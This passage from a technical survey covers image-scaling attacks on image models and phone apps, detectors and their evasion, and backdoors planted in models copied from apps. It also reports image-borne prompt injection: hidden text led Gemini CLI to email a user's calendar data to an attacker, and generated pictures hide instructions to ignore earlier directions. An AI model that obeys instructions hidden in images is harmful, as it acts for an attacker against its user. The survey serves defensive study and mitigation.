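The earlier flower photograph, with its ratio of 13.5, is easier to exploit because bilinear resizing reads at most 4 of every 182 pixels, or 2.2%. For a camera frame with a ratio of 1.6, bilinear resizing skips no pixels because its window is wider than the distance from one window to the next.

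### Whether people notice

Quiring and colleagues tested both halves of the attack. They took 600 ImageNet pictures as sources, paired each with a random target from another class, and crafted images for shrinking ratios between 2 and 10. They then classified the shrunken images with VGG19, a standard network. They counted an attack as successful if the network's top five predictions for the shrunken image and for the target shared a class.

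By that count, the attack always worked against OpenCV and TensorFlow. Against Pillow, it succeeded 87% of the time with bilinear scaling and 100% with the other methods. These figures are not enough to judge the attack, because an attacker can always succeed by overwriting the source with the target. So the researchers also showed crafted images to 36 people and asked whether they could see the source's class, the target's class or an unrelated one.

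With OpenCV and TensorFlow, people missed the hidden picture in most images once the ratio was above 5, but they spotted it every time with Pillow's bilinear and bicubic methods. The right answer was on the list they chose from, which made the hidden picture easier to find than it would be in everyday use. People glancing at a photograph on a phone would probably miss it more often.

Xiao and colleagues had earlier shown that the attack works without inside knowledge. They targeted four commercial image-recognition services, from Microsoft, Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent, which kept their resizing methods and sizes secret. They made 150 test pictures, each containing four small hidden images (a zebra, a dog, a rat and a cat). Each hidden image would appear only with one combination of size and resizing method, so the researchers could tell from a service's answer which combination it used.

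They then hid the same sheep in 935 photographs of other things. Three of the services ranked "sheep" or "goat" first for every image. Microsoft's service tagged more than 60% of the images as a sheep with a confidence above 0.9. All four companies acknowledged the problem, and three said they were fixing it.

The 935 photographs measured 800 by 600 pixels, which gives ratios between about 2.3 and 3.6 for these services. In the later study, most people missed the hidden picture only at higher ratios, so people might have noticed many of these sheep. The experiment counted only the services' answers.

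An attacker who targets an on-device model usually doesn't need test pictures to learn how the app resizes images. The model file gives the input size, and the app's code often shows the resizing method.

In August 2020, Konrad Rieck, who worked on *Adversarial Preprocessing*, said that no real attacks had been reported, according to TU Braunschweig (2020). The later cases described below are also demonstrations by researchers.

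### Which resizers phone apps use

Phone apps often use bilinear resizing, and the common defaults do not include anti-aliasing.

| Software | Method | Anti-aliasing |
|---|---|---|
| Google's sample code for the TFLite Support library | Bilinear, with nearest-neighbour as the alternative | Not mentioned |
| TensorFlow's and Keras's resize functions | Bilinear by default | Off by default |
| OpenCV 4.1 | Bilinear by default in the Caffe framework | None for bilinear |
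| Pillow 6.0, used through PyTorch | Bilinear by default | Always on for bilinear |

TFLite Support is a helper library that prepares images for TFLite models on Android. Google's sample code crops the picture to a square and specifies bilinear resizing, so anyone who copies the code gets that method. A TFLite helper package for Flutter, a toolkit for making one app for several platforms, also has a ResizeOp operation. According to pub.dev's *ResizeOp class*, it discards pixels when it shrinks an image, which is the weakness the attack exploits.

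The next two rows matter because teams train models with these libraries. TensorFlow's resize function has an anti-aliasing option that is off by default. The documentation shows the same default for the resize function in Keras, TensorFlow's simpler programming interface. If a team trained its model with this default, an app that matches the training code exactly will also skip pixels.

The published attack studies did not test Android's own bitmap functions or the resizing in Apple's frameworks, so a developer who uses these should measure how they resize images. The same applies to any library whose behaviour may have changed since 2020.

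A tester can check whether an app's resizer uses every pixel by filling a PNG of 2,016 by 2,016 pixels with random greys, with every value from 0 to 255 equally likely. The tester shrinks it to 224 by 224 pixels with the app's own resizing code and calculates the standard deviation of the pixel values before normalisation. The standard deviation of the original image is about 74. It stays there if the resizer reads only one pixel in 81, and falls to between 5 and 9 if the resizer uses them all.

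Odd ratios are a special case, so a tester who tried only one size could misidentify the resizing method. The test therefore needs a second picture, 1,792 pixels a side, which gives a ratio of 8. OpenCV-style bilinear resizing leaves the noise at 74 for the first picture and about 37 for the second.

### What spoils the attack

The crafted pixels must be exactly where the resizer reads them, so any earlier change the app makes to the picture can ruin the effect. Xiao and colleagues list cropping, blurring, sharpening, colour changes and rotation by an arbitrary angle as such changes. Mirroring the picture or flipping it upside down may not affect the attack, because some resizers give the same result in either direction.

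An attacker who knows exactly what the app does can often compensate for these obstacles. In Google's sample code, only the square crop comes before the resizing, and an attacker can avoid it by supplying a square picture. Rotation and normalisation come after the resizing, so they don't affect it.

Some pairs of source and target pictures also don't work well. For example, a white source with a black target needs dark dots all over a white background, which people may notice. An attacker who can choose the source can avoid such pairs.

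A live camera hinders the attack much more, because the sensor's pixels will not line up with those of a printed picture. The attack therefore mainly threatens apps that accept files. Saving the crafted picture as a JPEG is also likely to weaken the attack, because JPEG compression alters individual pixels. An app may therefore be harder to attack if it receives its pictures through a messaging service that recompresses them.

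### Hiding poisoned training images

An attacker who poisons training data risks someone looking at the pictures and noticing the changes. A black square in the corner of every fifth photograph of a dog, for example, is easy to spot. In *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks*, Quiring and Rieck (2020) tested whether a scaling attack can hide such changes until the training code shrinks the pictures.

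The researchers trained a network with an input of 32 by 32 pixels on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. The originals are already that size, so the researchers enlarged them to 256 by 256 so they could be shrunk. For the backdoor, they added a filled black square to the lower left corner of some training pictures and changed the labels to the attacker's class. With 5% of the training data altered, the attack almost always succeeded, and accuracy on ordinary pictures hardly changed. They excluded pictures of the target class when counting successes and averaged the results over all ten possible targets.

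Hiding the square with a scaling attack did not lower the success rate, whether the square was in the training pictures or in the pictures given to the finished model. The concealment was imperfect because a solid black square contrasts sharply with its surroundings and leaves unusual noise in the corner, but Quiring and Rieck say the noise is hard to detect in a quick check.

A second experiment did not change any labels. The attacker chooses one particular picture *Z*, say of a dog, that the model should later call a cat. A faint copy of it goes into many training pictures *X* of cats:

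$$X'=\alpha Z+(1-\alpha)X$$

Quiring and Rieck gave the dog picture a weight α of 0.3, so where the dog picture has a brightness of 40 and the cat picture 200, the blend is 0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 200 = 152. The blend would show a faint dog in the training picture, but the scaling attack hides it. The picture keeps its correct label, "cat", so both look right. Over 50 random pairs of classes, hiding the blend reduced the success rate only slightly. The researchers could not see the alteration even on close inspection, because it was spread thinly over the whole image. This attack affects one chosen picture, whereas the black square works on any picture that contains it.

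The set-up favoured the attacker. Because the ratio of 8 is a whole number, the TensorFlow version the researchers used reads only one pixel in 64. Only the researchers judged visibility. However, they did not try to find an efficient trigger, and they describe the amount of altered data as relatively high. An attacker with a better trigger might need to alter fewer pictures.

Which resizer the attacker has to fool depends on where the trigger is hidden. To hide it in the training data, the attacker must know how the training team shrinks its pictures, and the phone's resizer doesn't matter. Once the model has been trained on this data, the trigger can be a real object, such as a sticker on a road sign, that works through the camera without a scaling attack. To hide the trigger in a picture sent to the finished app, the attacker must fool the phone's resizer instead. In either case, anyone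 who looks at the shrunken picture can plainly see the trigger.

### Hidden instructions for vision-language models

Vision-language models take pictures and text as input and answer in text. Many follow written instructions in a picture, so an attacker can hide a sentence in it, much as earlier attackers hid an image of a wolf. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Newer models often accept pictures of any size, but the software around them may still shrink large ones.

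In August 2025, *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, by the security company Trail of Bits, described successful attacks of this kind on several products. The researchers chose pictures with large dark areas and altered the pixels that bicubic resizing weights most heavily. When the software shrank the picture, the dark background turned red and black text became visible against it.

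The most serious demonstration used Gemini CLI, a command-line tool for Google's Gemini models. A user gave it a harmless-looking picture, and the hidden text made it email data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker. The tool showed no preview of the shrunken picture. The theft also relied on a setting that let the model use Zapier, a service that connects apps, without asking the user to confirm each action.

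Trail of Bits also reports success against Google's Vertex AI Studio, Gemini's web and programming interfaces, Genspark (an AI assistant) and Google Assistant on an Android phone. It gives no success rates, so the results don't show how reliably the attack works. The researchers first had to identify each system's resizing method, using test pictures such as checkerboards and concentric circles.

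Zeeshan and Satti tried to automate the attack in *Chameleon* (December 2025). Their program sends an altered picture to the model, reads the answer, adjusts the picture and tries again. The abstract reports a success rate of 84.5% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, against 32.1% for "static" attacks, which do not adjust the picture.

Neither figure appears in the paper's results, which give 87 successes in 100 attempts for one search method and 91 in 100 for another. That difference could easily be chance. Outside the abstract, the paper does not describe the static attacks or give any results for them. The experiments used 20 images and one model.

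A deeper weakness in the design is that Zeeshan and Satti describe no control, such as giving the model a picture with the same alterations but not shrinking it. Without one, we can't tell whether the shrinking changed the model's answers or the noise alone was enough. Success rates were also nearly the same for nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic resizing, at 86–92%, which is surprising because the attack should depend on which pixels the resizer reads.

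Some of the paper's numbers are hard to reconcile. The first search method needed 23.4 rounds on average, and each round requires a call to the model, yet the paper reports only 12.47 calls per attempt. At the stated 26 seconds per call, 12.47 calls would take more than five minutes, but the reported average time is about two minutes.

The claim that people can't see the changes is also doubtful. The average alteration for that method corresponds to a similarity score of about 21 decibels, while Quiring and colleagues treated scores above 25 as a strong match. The comparison of 84.5% with 32.1% is too poorly supported to use in a risk assessment.

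None of this work demonstrates an attack on a model stored on a phone. The Gemini models, including the one that Zeeshan and Satti tested, ran on Google's servers. In the Google Assistant case, the user had an Android phone, but Trail of Bits does not say whether the phone or a server shrank the picture. Trail of Bits suggests that the attack could do more damage on phones and other small devices, where fixed input sizes are more common and weak resizing methods are readily available, but it left testing them to future work.

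## Choosing a resizing method and detecting crafted images

A developer can defend an app against image-scaling attacks by not shrinking pictures, by shrinking them with a method that uses every pixel, by repairing the pixels that a weak method reads, or by detecting and rejecting crafted pictures. For most phone apps, a method that uses every pixel is the best starting point, because it removes the weakness the attack exploits and needs little new code.

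### Avoiding or limiting the shrinking

Trail of Bits recommends limiting the dimensions of uploaded pictures instead of shrinking them. This suits models that accept pictures of many sizes, but a phone classifier usually takes one fixed size. Enlarging its input takes much more computation, because a picture 2,016 pixels on each side has 81 times as many pixels as one with sides of 224.

A size limit strict enough to stop the attack is also impractical for saved photographs. Bilinear resizing without anti-aliasing uses every pixel of the picture only up to a scaling ratio of 2. An app whose model takes a 224-pixel input would therefore have to reject images larger than 448 pixels a side, which includes almost every phone photograph. An app that uses the live camera can meet this limit more easily because it can request small frames.

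Some apps meet a size limit by asking the phone to load a smaller copy of the photograph. That copy comes from another resizer, which may also skip pixels, so the app may still be open to attack. A looser limit, such as 4,096 pixels a side, won't stop the attack but caps the time that slower defences need.

Trail of Bits also recommends showing users the picture that the model receives. This takes little extra work, since the app already has that picture in memory, but the preview has to show the picture after the last resize. The preview doesn't help when nobody sees it, as in an automatic content filter.

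### Using every pixel

Quiring and colleagues set two conditions for an ideal resizer. Its window must be at least as wide as the scaling ratio, so that every pixel is used, and it must give every pixel in the window the same weight. Area averaging meets both conditions. Pillow's bilinear and bicubic methods meet the first, since their windows are two and four times as wide as the ratio. Their weights are unequal, but neighbouring windows overlap, so a change made for one output pixel also affects the ones beside it.

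Suppose an attacker crafts a picture for a resizer that reads one pixel in each block, but the app uses area averaging. If β is the scaling ratio and the attacker has changed *n* pixels in a block, the output pixel can move by at most

$$\frac{255\,n}{\beta^2}$$

brightness levels. At a ratio of 9, one altered pixel moves the result by no more than 3.1 levels. At a ratio of 3 the limit is 28 levels, which can leave a visible trace.

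An attacker who knows about the averaging has to change far more pixels. To darken a block of 81 pixels, each with a brightness of 200, to an average of 20, the attacker must reduce the total brightness by 81 × 180 = 14,580. No pixel can lose more than 200, so at least 73 of the 81 must change, and anyone who opens the full-size picture will see the dark patch.

Quiring and colleagues found that the remaining traces were too weak to produce the attacker's chosen class, but the model still did not always predict the correct one. An attacker may therefore still be able to cause occasional errors.

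Area averaging can also blur detail that the model needs, and it takes longer because it reads more pixels. On a 2,016-by-2,016 picture, it reads about 4.1 million pixels, while bilinear resizing reads at most about 200,000. The phone has already decoded all 4.1 million, so one more pass may add little to the total time, but a team should time it on the slowest phone it supports.

Switching to another resizing method takes little code if the library offers one. In OpenCV and TensorFlow, the developer only has to change an option. An app based on Google's sample code for TFLite Support should shrink the picture with other code first. The random-grey test described earlier can confirm that the new method uses every pixel.

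### When a new resizer changes the model's input

Kim, Zheng and colleagues (2020) object in *Decamouflage* that robust resizing methods may be incompatible with systems built around existing methods. The concern is reasonable, because *SysNoise* found that even switching to a different bilinear resizing function can lower a model's accuracy.

The objection doesn't apply to a new app, whose team can use the robust method in training and on the phone from the start. For an existing app, the team should test the old weights with the new resizer, as it would after any mismatch with the training code, and retrain the model if it loses too much accuracy. In both cases, the team needs new reference tensors and should set the confidence threshold again because the scores may have shifted.

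If an app downloads a retrained model but still has the old resizing code, the model's input will be wrong. The app should therefore check that a model and its pre-processing belong together before using them.

Shrinking the training pictures with area averaging also protects against triggers that a scaling attack has hidden in them, because at most a faint trace of the triggers survives.

### Repairing the pixels that the resizer reads

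A team that cannot change the resizer can clean the picture before shrinking it. Quiring and colleagues propose a selective median filter, which finds the pixels the resizer will read and replaces each with the median of the pixels around it. The window for this median is twice the scaling ratio in each direction. The filter leaves out the other pixels the resizer will read, since the attacker may have altered those too.

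In the earlier nine-pixel example, the attacker changed the second and eighth pixels from 200 to 20. The pixels around each are all 200, so the filter restores both, and the shrunken row becomes 200, 200, 200. Area averaging gave 140, 200, 140, which still contains a trace of the attack.

An attacker who knows about the filter has to alter about half the pixels in a window to control its median. That is a smaller share than the 73 in 81 they had to alter to make a large change under averaging, but Quiring and colleagues found that attackers still could not control the median without leaving obvious marks.

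The median filter is slow for large pictures. At a ratio of 9, each window contains 18 × 18 = 324 pixels. A resizer that reads one pixel per block needs 50,176 windows, so the filter handles about 16.3 million values for each colour, four times the number in the picture. With bilinear resizing at a ratio of 8, it handles 16 times the number in the picture. The work for each repaired pixel grows with the square of the ratio, so an attacker could slow the app down with a huge picture unless the app limits picture size.

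For apps that need more speed, Quiring and colleagues suggest replacing each pixel with a randomly chosen neighbour. This requires no sorting but makes the picture grainier. The same photograph can also produce slightly different tensors each time, so a tester would have to make the random choices repeatable before running a reference-tensor test.

### How the detectors work

A detector leaves the picture unchanged and decides whether to accept it. Researchers have tried three main approaches.

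The first is to shrink the picture, enlarge it again and compare the result with the original:

1. Shrink the picture to the model's input size, using the resizer that the attacker is expected to target.
2. Enlarge the result to the original size.
3. Calculate the mean squared error, which is the average of the squared differences between matching pixels.
4. Reject the picture if the error exceeds a threshold.

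Shrinking an image and enlarging it again removes only fine detail from an ordinary photograph, but turns a crafted one into the hidden picture. The crafted row of nine pixels shrinks to 20, 200, 20. If each value then fills three pixels, four of the nine differ from the crafted row by 180, which gives a mean squared error of 14,400. The unaltered row gives an error of 0. Even if the app uses area averaging, the detector must shrink images with a method that skips pixels, or the hidden picture won't appear.

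The second approach is to filter the picture and compare the result with the original. Kim and colleagues use a minimum filter, which replaces each small block of pixels with its darkest value. This spreads the dark crafted pixels until the hidden picture becomes visible. They then compare the filtered picture with the original by mean squared error or by SSIM, a similarity score based on brightness, contrast and structure. A later version of the method uses the selective median filter instead and checks how much the repair has changed the picture.

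The last approach looks for a regular pattern. The crafted pixels lie on a grid, so they add a signal that repeats at a fixed distance. A Fourier transform, which describes a picture as a sum of waves, turns this repetition into bright peaks in the frequency spectrum. If the shrunken picture is *m′* pixels high and *n′* wide, the peaks lie at

$$(c_m+k_1m',\;c_n+k_2n')$$

where *c* marks the centre of the spectrum and *k* is a whole number between −β/2 and β/2. When a picture shrinks from 2,016 to 224 pixels, *k* runs from −4 to 4 in each direction. The detector therefore knows 80 places to look, apart from the centre, which is bright in any picture.

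### How well they work

In *Decamouflage*, Kim and colleagues chose their thresholds using 1,000 ordinary and 1,000 crafted images from a 2017 machine-learning competition. They then tested the detectors on the same number from another collection, Caltech 256. In a harder test, they set most of the thresholds from ordinary images alone, as a team with no examples of the attack would have to do.

A majority vote of the three detectors was right for 99.8% of pictures in the harder test. It accepted 0.2% of crafted pictures and rejected 0.1% of ordinary ones. The detectors took between 3 and 174 milliseconds per picture, depending on the method, on a desktop computer rather than a phone. The fastest counts bright points in the picture's frequency spectrum and reports an attack if it finds more than one.

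That low-compute method failed when Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023) later compared it with many others in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*. They used 585 ordinary and 585 crafted ImageNet pictures for each combination of library and resizing method, half to set thresholds that allowed 1% false alarms and half for the test. Their own frequency methods check only the places where peaks should appear. "Peak distance" measures how far the strongest peaks are from those places, and "peak spectrum" measures how bright the spectrum is there.

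| Detector | Whole picture replaced | Faint overlay | Small black square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak distance | 100.00% | 99.73% | 80.98% |
| Peak spectrum | 99.90% | 99.71% | 89.81% |
| Median repair, compared by SSIM | 99.80% | 93.47% | 50.15% |
| Shrink and enlarge, compared by squared error | 98.54% | 60% or less | 49.68% |
| Minimum filter, compared by SSIM | 85.15% | 60% or less | 49.80% |
| Counting bright points, as in *Decamouflage* | 50.00% | 60% or less | 50.00% |

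The figures are accuracies averaged over the resizing methods, and 50% is no better than guessing. The overlay gave the hidden picture a weight of 0.3. The black square was a backdoor trigger covering 225 pixels, or about 0.4% of the shrunken picture.

Counting every bright point fails partly because ordinary pictures can have them too, for example when they show the regularly spaced bars of a car's radiator grille. The comparison also revealed a likely error in *Decamouflage*, which reports that mean squared error separates crafted pictures from ordinary ones but that PSNR, a score in decibels, does not. PSNR is calculated directly from the mean squared error, so the two must work equally well. Quiring, Müller and Rieck suspect a number overflow in the code.

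For small triggers, overall accuracy overstates the share of crafted pictures caught, because half the pictures were ordinary and the detectors accepted about 99% of those. Peak spectrum's overall accuracy of 89.81% therefore means that it caught about 81% of the crafted pictures. Two further methods, which compare the picture patch by patch, reached accuracies of about 76% but caught only about 54% of the crafted pictures. The 2023 paper describes these methods as detecting at least three in four attacks, which confuses accuracy with the share of attacks caught. Accuracy also depends on the trigger's pattern, and peak spectrum's fell to 78.77% with a rainbow-coloured square.

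False alarms are a serious problem if attacks are rare. If one picture in 10,000 is crafted, a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate would reject about 100 ordinary pictures for every crafted one it caught. The app could resize flagged pictures again with area averaging instead of rejecting them, but then it might as well use area averaging for every picture.

### Attackers who know the detector

An attacker can study a detector that runs on the phone, including its thresholds, so results against an attacker who knows nothing about the detector are of limited use. *Decamouflage* argues that three detectors are harder to fool than one, but it does not test them against an attacker who tries to fool them.

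Quiring, Müller and Rieck tested this and found their frequency methods easy to evade. When they weakened the expected peaks to a fifth of their strength, the accuracy of the peak spectrum method fell from 99.85% to 63.10% for whole-picture attacks. The attack still worked for 83.71% of the pictures, though they lost brightness and contrast. Adding false peaks reduced the accuracy of the peak distance method to 61.88%, and the attack still succeeded 99.32% of the time.

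Small triggers were even easier to hide. Removing the expected peaks entirely lowered the detector's accuracy from 87.05% to 33.06% without reducing the trigger's success rate of about 77%. Crafted pictures appear to have made up two-thirds of this test, so an accuracy of 33% means the detector missed nearly all of them.

Shrinking and enlarging should be harder to fool because enlarging uses every pixel of the small picture, so a hidden picture that reaches the model must also appear in the comparison. Quiring, Müller and Rieck base this argument on the libraries' source code and did not test the detector with an adaptive attack. The argument applies only when the attacker replaces most of the picture, because this detector cannot find small triggers. An informed attacker can hide small triggers from even the best detectors, and the patch methods miss almost half of them even when the attacker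 does not try to evade detection.

The same study measured how saving crafted pictures as JPEGs affected the attacks. The success rate of whole-picture attacks fell to 84.64% at quality 90 and 24.32% at quality 50, while the rate for small triggers stayed between 74% and 77%. Recompressing uploads is therefore a poor defence against a hidden backdoor trigger.

An attacker can also combine the resizer's weakness with an adversarial example. Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2021), in *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, hide the changes that make the model misclassify the original picture, which are much smaller than those needed to hide a complete second one. Their attacker sees only the final label and tries many variations, choosing each at the small size and then calculating how to alter the large picture to produce it. The researchers tested the attack against five defences, including a median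 filter and a random filter, and report getting past four. This could be practical on a phone, because an attacker can run their own copy of the app as often as they like.

A team can still use detectors to search a training collection for crafted pictures, or to find out whether someone is attacking the app. Given these results, though, detectors should not be the only protection, and Quiring, Müller and Rieck also advise using them alongside a method that prevents the attack.

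### Generated pictures that reveal text when they shrink

Area averaging stops attacks that rely on skipped pixels, but it may not stop a picture whose overall pattern of light and dark contains a message. In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) make such pictures with an image generator. They give it a short text, such as an instruction to ignore earlier directions, and a description of a busy scene, such as woven fabric or dense foliage. The generator follows the shapes of the letters as it draws the scene.

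Suppose a resizer shrinks a picture from 512 to 64 pixels a side, so each output pixel represents a block of 64 input pixels. In a pixel-sampling attack, a block might contain 63 pixels of brightness 200 and one of 20. Averaging them gives 197, which almost removes the attacker's change. But averaging can also reveal a letter hidden in a generated picture of leaves. The leaves inside the letter might alternate between brightness 60 and 140, while those around it alternate between 120 and 200. Both areas look like leaves at full size, but averaging turns them into 100 and 160, which makes the letter stand out. This happens even when the resizer works correctly, and a median filter does not help because the neighbouring pixels carry the same pattern.

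To improve the generator, Zhao and colleagues made 5,000 pictures at a time and asked a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL, what text it could read in each one at both sizes. They kept the pictures whose text the model could read only at 64 pixels, trained the generator on them and repeated the process. For the main test, they paired 30 texts with 10 scenes to make 300 pictures. They counted a picture as a success if a model reported the text after the picture was shrunk but not at 512 pixels.

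| Size after shrinking | Average success over four models |
|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 58.75% |
| 128 × 128 | 17.68% |
| 224 × 224 | 6.85% |
| 336 × 336 | 5.60% |

Results at 64 pixels ranged from 54.33% to 62.67% across the four models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.5-Plus and Gemini 3 Flash). An existing generator achieved much of the effect without the extra training, reaching 41.08%.

The fall at larger sizes is reassuring but doesn't show that a phone model with a 224-pixel input is safe. Zhao and colleagues trained the generator on pictures that worked at 64 pixels, then tested the pictures it made at all four sizes. Every picture also started at 512 pixels, so the shrinking ratio was only about 2.3 at 224, compared with 8 at 64. They did not test pictures of 1,792 pixels, which would have a ratio of 8 when shrunk to 224.

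They also did not ask people whether the text was visible at full size. They asked the models specifically about text, words and messages, which probably made the models more likely to report any they found.

A model may read a hidden instruction without following it. In another test, programs that used GPT-4o or Gemini 3 Flash to operate a web page were given these pictures and then completed a task. Gemini reported the hidden text in 67.67% of cases, compared with 37.33% for pictures from a baseline method. It took an action that served the attacker in only 4.00% of cases, compared with 2.33% for the baseline. Out of 300 cases, that is 12 compared with 7, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

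### ScaleGuard and the limits of choosing a better resizer

Zhao and colleagues tested defences on a separate set of 100 pictures, with Qwen2.5-VL as the target. The attack succeeded on 68% of the pictures without a defence. It succeeded on 67% with area averaging, median repair or slight blurring, 68% with random masking, and 69% with JPEG compression followed by area averaging. None of the differences was statistically significant.

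Their own detector, ScaleGuard, compares the text a model extracts from a picture at different sizes. It makes nine small versions of the picture, using three resizing methods at each of 256, 128 and 64 pixels. It rejects the picture if text appears consistently in the small versions but is missing from the 512-pixel version.

On 70 new crafted pictures, ScaleGuard reduced the attack's success rate from 61.4% (43 pictures) to 24.3% (17 pictures). Zhao and colleagues then retrained the generator once on pictures that had evaded the detector. On another 40 pictures, the adapted attack succeeded 42.5% of the time without ScaleGuard and 15.0% with it. A determined attacker would adapt more than once and might succeed more than 15.0% of the time against ScaleGuard.

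ScaleGuard rejected none of the 70 ordinary pictures in the first test, but with so few pictures, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 4%. The attack's success rates also depend heavily on how strictly one judges whether a model has read the text. With an exact-match rule, the first result became 15.7% without ScaleGuard and 5.7% with it. The proportional reduction is similar, but the attack looks much less dangerous.

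The detector has to examine ten versions of every picture, and Zhao and colleagues do not report how long this takes. Running a vision-language model ten times on a phone could be too slow for ordinary use. A plain image classifier doesn't follow written instructions, so an app that uses one only to name plants has little reason to run the detector.

Area averaging removes the cause of attacks that rely on skipped pixels, so Trail of Bits is too pessimistic about these attacks when it warns against trying to find the least vulnerable resizing algorithm. Its warning is based partly on the fact that attacks are not restricted to nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic resizing. The warning is sound for apps whose models can follow instructions in a picture, because even a perfectly accurate resizer can reveal hidden text. Such an app should ask the user to confirm any sensitive action that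 text in a picture could have prompted, whichever resizer it uses.

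## How backdoors are put into models taken from apps

An attacker who copies a model out of a published app usually gets the weights and the computation graph, but not the training data. Researchers have shown two ways to add a backdoor without that data. DeepPayload adds operations to the graph that detect a trigger and overwrite the model's output. BARWM converts the model to a trainable form, then retrains it on images with a hidden text string. In both cases the attacker still has to get the altered model onto someone's phone, usually by repackaging the app.

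### BadNets and the problem of frozen models

BadNets, which researchers at New York University published in 2017, was one of the first backdoor attacks on neural networks. It poisons the training data so that a simple pattern, such as a white square, triggers the backdoor.

*DeepPayload* (Li, Hua and colleagues, 2021) gives two reasons why training a backdoor into a model doesn't suit a published app. The attacker is too late to poison the training data, and the weights in a compiled model are frozen. TrojanNN, an attack from 2018, doesn't need the original data because it calculates a trigger from the network itself and retrains on a small generated set. But it still has to train the model, and its triggers are irregular patches of pixels that are hard to reproduce in front of a camera.

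Because models taken from apps have frozen weights, Li and colleagues designed an attack in 2021 that does not retrain or change the original network. BARWM later converted such models back into trainable ones, so frozen weights were less of an obstacle than they had seemed.

### How DeepPayload chooses between two answers

A backdoor in ordinary software can be a single "if" statement. A neural network has no equivalent, because the framework runs every operation in the graph on every image. Li and colleagues therefore built the choice out of arithmetic:

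$$y=a\,m+b\,(1-m)$$

Here *b* is the original network's output, *a* is a fixed output that the attacker stores in the graph, and *m* is 1 if the image contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph scores of 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog", and the attacker has stored 0.01 and 0.99. Without the trigger, *m* is 0 and the app receives the original scores. With the trigger, *m* is 1 and the app receives 0.01 and 0.99.

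A second, much smaller network supplies *m*. This trigger detector reads the same tensor as the original network, resizes it to 160 by 160 and estimates the probability that the trigger is present. The switch is meant to flip at 0.5. (The formula printed in the paper turns any positive number into 1, and a probability is almost never exactly 0, so a working version has to subtract the threshold first.)

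The stored output can be an embedding instead of a class. Many face-recognition models produce embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for two photographs of the same person. An attacker with a photograph of the phone's owner can calculate the owner's embedding and store it as *a*. The app then accepts anyone who shows the trigger. Li and colleagues demonstrated this on a simple face-authentication app, and also made a traffic-sign app classify a stop sign with a sticker on it as "no stopping".

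To train the detector, the researchers took five photographs of each trigger and pasted them into 13,394 ImageNet pictures at random sizes, angles and brightness levels. They pasted unrelated pictures into other copies so that the detector would not learn to react to anything that looked pasted in. The detector keeps only the strongest response at each of several scales, from patches 7 pixels wide to 91, so a small trigger in a corner counts as much as a large one in the middle.

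The whole detector has 30,625 weights, which take up about 120 kilobytes at full precision. That is less than 1% of the size of MobileNetV2, so the backdoor is hard to detect from the size of the model file. It is much easier to detect from the graph, which now contains a path from input to output that bypasses the network.

### Testing the trigger on real photographs

Li and colleagues asked 30 people to take 12 photographs each, some indoors, some outdoors and some of faces, with and without triggers the participants had made themselves. This is a better test than those in most backdoor papers, because the pictures came from many cameras and were all new to the detector.

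In the table below, precision is the share of the detector's alarms that were correct, and recall is the share of triggered photographs it found. The paper gives only percentages, and the last two columns show the counts that fit them.

| Trigger | Precision | Recall | Triggered photographs found | False alarms on clean photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert icon on a phone screen | 97.4% | 89.3% | 75 of 84 | 2 of 86 |
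| Handwritten letter T | 98.0% | 58.1% | 50 of 86 | 1 of 86 |
| Face mask | 85.7% | 73.2% | 60 of 82 | 10 of 86 |

Recall is the figure closest to an attack success rate. The 93.5% "success rate" in the abstract is the icon detector's accuracy on clean and triggered photographs combined.

Testing an attack only on edited images can overstate how well it works, as the handwritten letter shows. The detector's recall was 94.1% on pictures with a pasted letter, but 58.1% on photographs of letters that people had written themselves. A real attacker may do better than the lower figure suggests because, as Li and colleagues point out, they can write the letter the same way every time and adjust the distance and lighting.

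The face mask would be a poor choice for an attacker who wants to stay hidden. Six of its ten false alarms came from the 29 clean portraits, so a face app with this backdoor would malfunction on about one in five ordinary portraits.

### The cost in speed and accuracy

The branch added between 0.2 and 1.3 milliseconds to each prediction in five well-known networks. Li and colleagues ran this test on a server, so the figures do not carry over to a phone. Hua, Bai and colleagues later put a similar branch into models on a mid-range Android phone in *MalModel* (2024). The time for a MobileNetV2 prediction rose from 147 milliseconds to about 162, and the largest increase for any network was 39 milliseconds. Users would be unlikely to notice either delay.

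On 2,000 ordinary ImageNet images, accuracy fell by between 0.9 and 1.4 percentage points. Since the original network is intact, the branch can only do this through false alarms, which replace a correct answer with the attacker's. If *A* is the accuracy before the attack and *q* is the share of clean images that set off the trigger, the accuracy afterwards is roughly

$$A'\approx(1-q)\,A$$

This assumes that false alarms are equally likely on images the network gets right and images it gets wrong, and it ignores the one image in 1,000 that shows the attacker's class. ResNet50's accuracy fell from 68.9% to 68.0%, so *q* is about 1.3%. For the other four networks, *q* is between 1.4% and 2.0%, which agrees with the 2 false alarms in 86 photographs.

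Most accuracy tests would not detect a drop that small. Someone who still has the developer's original model could find the backdoor by running both models on the same images, because every false alarm changes the answer to the same class.

### Why 62 of 116 apps resisted

Li and colleagues then searched 43,507 apps from Google Play for TensorFlow or TFLite models and found 116 apps with at least one. Their automatic tool put a backdoor into the models of 54 (46.6%). An app counted as a success if it ran normally with the altered model. The paper shows the trigger working in only three of the 54.

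| Why the attack failed | Apps |
|---|---|
| The app resisted repackaging, for example by checking its own signature | 34 |
| The tool could not decode the model file | 18 |
| The model did not take a three-colour image | 8 |
| The model took integers, which did not fit the trigger detector | 2 |

Li and colleagues considered only the 34 apps in the first row to be effectively protected. They attributed the other 28 failures to limits of their prototype that they expected an attacker could fix. If so, the method would work on 82 of the 116 apps, or 71%. That figure may be too high, because some of the files that the tool could not decode may have been encrypted.

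The 54 apps include a payment app with more than 100 million downloads and several demonstration apps with a few thousand or fewer. The figure shows that many developers left their models open to replacement in 2021, but it doesn't measure how many of those models protected anything valuable. It also excludes apps that download their model after installation. To replace the model in one of those apps, an attacker would have to intercept the download or overwrite the stored file.

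### How BARWM retrains a copy

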